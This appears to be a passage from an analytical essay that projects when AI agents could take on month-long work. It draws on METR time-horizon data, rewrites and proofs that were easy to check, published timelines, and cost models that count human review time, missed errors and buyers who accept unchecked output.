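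Piirainen, who uses Bun for his own software, reports in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that the project had more than 5,000 open pull requests by August. He also quotes Sumner as saying that most of Bun's pull requests now come from Claude prompting Claude. In one month the AI account made 15,800 commits and Sumner made 790. Nobody could read changes carefully at that rate, so the quality of the software depends mainly on tests and AI reviewers. Good tests can protect Bun's existing behaviour, but a new feature needs new tests, and someone has to decide whether those tests check for the right behaviour.

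### Why these jobs were unusually easy to check

People chose these jobs partly because they could check the results. Sumner wanted a mechanical port because he could reuse Bun's tests, and Alpöge could prove a statement that Mathlib already contained. Companies have found rewrites attractive more generally. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) describes another Microsoft team that moved a live product from Python to Rust. These cases are consistent with the idea that agents do best on work that is easy to verify, but they aren't enough to test it, because there is no comparable set of large jobs without good checks.

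Most of the work of writing the specifications had also been done beforehand. Mathlib's contributors had spent years defining the mathematics, and Bun's developers had been building their program and its tests since 2021. A company that wants an agent to spend a month building a new product starts with neither, so it would have to write the tests and decide what the product should do in thousands of situations. A fair comparison with doing the work by hand would include that time.

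Published accounts are probably biased towards success as well, since companies have little reason to describe in detail a rewrite they abandoned after two weeks. Lockwood points out that two earlier showpieces, Anthropic's C compiler and a web browser from the coding company Cursor, had received no changes for months by July 2026. Neither was necessarily a failure, since a demonstration doesn't need maintenance, but their size is little evidence that anyone could rely on them.

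The sources also have interests in the outcome. Alpöge, Sernau and Sumner work for Anthropic, and GitHub sells the agent that helped rewrite its software. This hardly matters for the proofs, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks, and mathematicians at other institutions did. Outsiders can run Bun's tests too, but they cannot verify how long its developers spent reviewing code, or how long the same work would have taken without AI.

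## Projecting to month-long tasks with checking included

A skilled person with a full-time job works about 160 hours a month. Kinniment and colleagues put the 50 percent horizons of public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, so the horizon has to grow by a factor of 5.9, or about 2.6 doublings, to reach a month. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take a little over nine months, until late August 2027.

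If the 80 percent horizon is a fifth as long and grows at the same rate, it reaches 160 hours in about 18 months, around May 2028. Neither date accounts for checking. Delegating a month of work could start to save labour well before August 2027 if the result is quick to check, or years later if it isn't.

### Published projections

Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, reach nearly the same date from older data. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of METR's horizons for leading models released since 2023, excluding horizons above 16 hours, and found a doubling time of 129 days. The 50 percent horizon had already passed an eight-hour workday. On this line, the 50 percent horizon reaches a 40-hour workweek around December 2026 and a 167-hour workmonth around September 2027. A line fitted to models released since 2019 rises more slowly and gives November 2027 and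 November 2028 instead. The 80 percent horizon reaches a workmonth in September 2028 on the faster line and August 2030 on the slower one.

The faster line passes 27 hours in around October 2026, about a month before METR reported that figure. The slower line doesn't reach 27 hours until the summer of 2027, so it already looks out of date. Malo and colleagues also tested how an earlier forecast would have done by fitting a line only to models released before February 2025. All eight leading models that followed exceeded its predictions, typically by a factor of 3.6.

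Forecasters at METR have had similar trouble predicting progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a January prediction that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66, and Cotra considered the prediction much too low. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to the January prediction, but METR measured it on harder tasks.

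Growth in time horizons could slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that doubling times would return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large fraction of computing budgets and companies can no longer scale it up so quickly. METR's November update shows no sign of a slowdown. If the doubling time rose to seven months now, the 50 percent horizon would take 18 months instead of nine to reach 160 hours.

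Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect growth to speed up instead. They forecast that 2027 will probably bring an AI researcher that a company would rather keep than its entire human research staff. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it did historically, mostly because of AI's contribution. A company that made that choice would have no human researchers to check the work, so the forecast implies that AI will be able to both do research and judge it. OpenAI has a more modest timetable, aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. It reported in September 2026 that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction.

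### A cost model with review included

None of these projections includes the cost of checking. An economic model from February 2026 does, using Hamilton's Weibull curve with κ at 0.7. For a task of T hours that a user retries until an attempt passes review,

cost per accepted output = T × (c + r × w) / p

where c is the computing cost per hour of task length, w is the hourly cost of a person, r is the review share and p is the chance of success. A person doing the task costs T × w. The model's standard values are $17.60 for c, $150 for w and 20 percent for r, so review costs $30 per hour of task length and makes up 63 percent of the cost of using the agent.

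Even with free computing, review alone costs more than doing the work unless p is greater than r, the break-even condition from earlier. On this curve, the 50 percent horizon h therefore has to satisfy

h > T / (log₂(1/r))^(1/κ)

For a 160-hour task, the minimum horizon is 29 hours at a review share of 10 percent, 48 hours at 20 percent and 73 hours at 30 percent. These figures exclude computing costs, so cheaper computing can't lower them. At a review share of 20 percent, adding the model's standard computing cost raises the minimum from 48 hours to about 78. A computing cost of 3 percent of the cost of human labour, which is typical in METR's data, raises it to about 55 instead.

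The model's dates are now much too late. It starts from a five-hour horizon in February 2026 and doubles it every seven months, which puts the 48-hour minimum in January 2028 and a 160-hour horizon in January 2029. But Opus 4.6's horizon was already more than twice the starting figure in February 2026. By November 2026, METR's figure was 27 hours, more than twice the 12 hours the model implied.

If the projection starts from 27 hours but keeps the seven-month doubling time, the date for a 160-hour horizon moves from January 2029 to May 2028. Shortening the doubling time to 3.6 months as well moves that date to August 2027 and the date for the 48-hour minimum to February 2027.

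One version of the model is more pessimistic because it assumes that better agents cost more to run. In this version, computing costs $80 per hour of task length by August 2029, and a month-long task costs 12 percent more than human labour even though the agent succeeds 65 percent of the time. METR's data give little support for that assumption, since computing costs near the horizon have stayed at a few percent of the cost of human labour as models improved. A bigger problem is that the model uses the same review share for tasks of any length.

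### What the review exponent does to the date

In the following table, the review share changes with task length. The table is an illustration, not a forecast. I assume that an 8-hour task has a review share of 20 percent, that success follows METR's curve with k at 0.86, and that the horizon starts at 27 hours on 20 November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months. I also assume that computing is free and that checkers catch every failure. In the last column, the user tries the agent once and does the task by hand if it fails.

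| Review exponent | Review share at 160 hours | Horizon needed to break even | Wait to break even | Wait to save a quarter of the labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 32 hours | 1 month | 8 months |
| 1.3 | 49% | 154 hours | 9 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 89% | about 1,900 hours | 22 months | Never |
| 1.6 | 121% | None is enough | Never | Never |

With an exponent of 1, delegating month-long tasks breaks even in December 2026, eight months before the 50 percent horizon reaches a month, because the agent only has to succeed one time in five. With an exponent of 1.3, the review share is close to 50 percent, so delegation breaks even at almost the same time as the extrapolated 50 percent horizon reaches a month.

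With an exponent of 1.5, an agent has to succeed on 89 percent of month-long tasks to break even, which corresponds to a 50 percent horizon of almost a full working year. That horizon is projected for September 2028. Even a perfect agent would then save only 11 percent of the labour. Above an exponent of about 1.54, checking takes longer than doing the work, so even a perfect agent would save no labour.

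The exponent matters more than most other uncertainties in the projection. A seven-month doubling time would roughly double the waits, to 2, 18 and 43 months. If METR's horizons are wrong by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered possible, the dates would shift by about four months in either direction. Computing costs equal to 3 percent of the cost of human labour would add only one or two months. With a constant failure rate instead of METR's curve, the waits would be 5, 9 and 19 months.

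The starting review share is just as important. If checking an 8-hour task took 10 percent of the task's length instead of 20, the wait at an exponent of 1.5 would fall from 22 months to 8. At 1.6, delegation would break even in about a year instead of never. At an exponent of 1.5, halving the checking time therefore shortens the wait as much as making the agent's horizon 15 times longer.

### Shorter horizons on ordinary work

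Horizons on ordinary work are much shorter than 27 hours, and OpenAI's internal data give some idea of how fast they are growing. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents' success rate on delegated research tasks between March and October rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for those of four to eight hours.

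On METR's curve, those rates correspond to a 50 percent horizon of about 40 minutes in March and between 2.3 and 2.8 hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled every three to four months, about as fast as on METR's benchmark. If horizons on real tasks stay about a tenth as long as on the benchmark, they will trail it by about a year. The waits in the table then become roughly 13, 21 and 35 months, and with an exponent of 1.5 the break-even date is in late 2029.

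The mix of tasks changed over the period, so some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. Naam also notes that OpenAI's internal 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark extrapolations suggest. This slower growth matters most for work that is slow to check, since a user with a review share of 89 percent needs success rates above 80 percent. Naam's estimate of 12 minutes for the 80 percent horizon, combined with 2.5 hours for the 50 percent horizon, gives a k of only 0.55. With an exponent of 1.5, the wait would then be about three and a half years, even with doublings every 3.6 months.

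Past growth rates may also overstate the models' progress. The trend line that Malo and colleagues fitted to data since 2023 starts with GPT-4, whose time horizon was four minutes. More than a third of the doublings from there to 16 hours were below 30 minutes, in the range where Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Progress from 27 hours to 160 won't be made easier in this way, unless difficulty also levels off over some range of longer tasks that nobody has measured.

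Errors in the task lengths may also have inflated the 27-hour figure, as METR suspects they did for earlier models. Its tentative correction of about 30 percent would add about two months to the waits, and a correction of 60 percent, the top of its range, would add about five months.

It may be impossible to confirm when the horizon reaches a month. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks would take 16,000 hours if each task took 160 hours, five times as long as for the 32-hour tasks discussed in *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. Researchers can save some of this time by choosing tasks with a ready-made answer. *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) presents an Epoch AI benchmark in which agents rebuild entire programs without seeing the original source code. But a benchmark built this way can only measure long horizons on work that is unusually easy to check.

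### Errors found late and reviews along the way

The table assumes perfect checking, which is least realistic for long tasks. Suppose instead that checkers catch 90 percent of failures, and that each missed failure causes a loss equal to five times the labour of the task. With an exponent of 1, the horizon needed to break even rises from 32 hours to 115, and the wait rises from one month to more than seven. With an exponent of 1.3, the wait rises from 9 months to about 13, and with an exponent of 1.5, it rises from 22 months to 24.

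Missed failures make the biggest difference when checking is quick, because users would otherwise tolerate an agent that usually fails. Each missed failure may also cause a larger loss on longer tasks. If colleagues build on a month of faulty analysis for another month before anyone notices, they may have to redo both months of work.

An error is less serious if it is found at the end of a run, before anyone uses the result. The February model assumes that an agent needs two to four days for a task that takes a person two weeks. At that speed, a failed attempt at a month-long task would waste about a week of waiting, plus the time people spent reviewing it.

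Reviews along the way can reduce that time considerably. With the February model's curve, a 40-hour horizon and a constant review share of 20 percent, an attempt at a 160-hour task succeeds 16 percent of the time. A user who reviews only finished attempts therefore spends an average of 199 hours on review before accepting one, which is longer than doing the task by hand. If the user instead divides the work into ten 16-hour parts and has the agent repeat each part until it passes, the reviews take 46 hours in total, plus the time needed to define the parts and check that they fit together.

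Without the reviews, dividing the work lowers the chance of success. Each 16-hour part succeeds 69 percent of the time, so all ten succeed on the first try only 2.6 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for a single long run. This is because, on this curve, an agent is most likely to fail near the start of a task, and dividing the work makes it start ten tasks instead of one.

A firm that can divide its projects in this way could therefore save labour on month-long work well before agents have month-long horizons. But people would have to be available for at least ten reviews, because the agent would never do more than two task-days of work without one.

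### Buyers who accept unchecked work

All of this assumes that users insist on checking. Thorough human review was hardly possible for the Craft suite, a recent open-source project that aims to replace products such as Photoshop, Word and AutoCAD. Malo and colleagues report that its developers created 12 applications between 30 September and 7 October 2026. After 12 days of public development, the suite had 2.6 million lines of code, and at least 61 percent of the commits listed an AI as co-author. Reading the code once at 200 lines an hour would take one person more than six years of full-time work.

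The code includes almost 31,000 test functions, so automated tests checked some of it. But in its own roadmaps, the project rated the typical application only 50 percent ready for real work. The project's files nonetheless had 4.1 million downloads, including automatic updates. Someone who wants to crop a photo may not mind a few bugs, and can see at once whether the crop worked.

Suppliers of professional work have a stronger incentive to skip review. In the February model, a supplier earns about $8,500 per two-week task without human review and about $3,300 with it. The advantage doesn't last if clients notice bad work. With ten tasks per client each month, almost every client notices at least one failure a month. If 10 percent of them leave each time, the supplier that reviews its work has the higher monthly profit by about month 7 and the higher total profit by about month 15. If half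 of them leave, this happens by about month 3 and month 5, respectively.

Those numbers depend on guesses about how clients behave, but the difference between kinds of business is plausible. A client that orders ten reports a month soon learns which supplier is careless, but one that buys a single audit a year may take several years to find out. A manager who relies on an unchecked internal analysis may never trace a bad decision back to it. Where errors are this slow to surface, firms could start delegating month-long tasks well before the table's dates, while losses from missed errors build up unnoticed.

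### The case that checking will not delay adoption

There is good reason to think users won't wait for checking to become easy before using agents. At OpenAI, the typical researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October 2026, at public prices. In a survey of 101 people there, the median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Yet OpenAI's agents fail at about two thirds of tasks that take people four to eight hours. The Rundown AI notes that the company's researchers complain about "AI slop" and agents' poor research judgment, but they evidently still find the tools worth using. Either they can spot failures quickly or they get a lot of value from partly successful attempts.

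Agents have also already done some month-long work. Cotra's post mentions a web browser, a C compiler and a port of a large game, each of which would have taken people weeks or months. The results weren't perfect, but they were better than most people would have expected from the agents' measured horizons. On METR's own suite, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, but only four reliably. Occasional success is enough where good tests exist, because a user can run many attempts and keep one that passes.

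Horizons are also growing tenfold every year at the current rate, so even with an exponent of 1.3, month-long delegation of checkable work is less than a year away. A firm planning for 2028 could reasonably ignore the delay from checking, and AI checkers might shorten it further by lowering the review share.

The optimistic case is weakest for work with a high exponent and no tests. A longer horizon raises the success rate, but it doesn't make the output quicker to check. Heavy use doesn't prove that users are saving labour, particularly if they don't count review time or the cost of errors they have yet to find.

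Data on what firms buy are mixed so far. In a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026 that Malo and colleagues cite, 32 percent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents. In the US national accounts, however, packaged software rose from 46.3 to 49.6 percent of software investment between 2022 and 2025, while software firms built for themselves fell from 14.0 to 13.3 percent. The accounts value in-house software by what firms pay their developers, so they would miss any extra software the same developers produced with agents. The survey counts decisions to build, but doesn't show whether the resulting software worked or how long anyone spent checking it.
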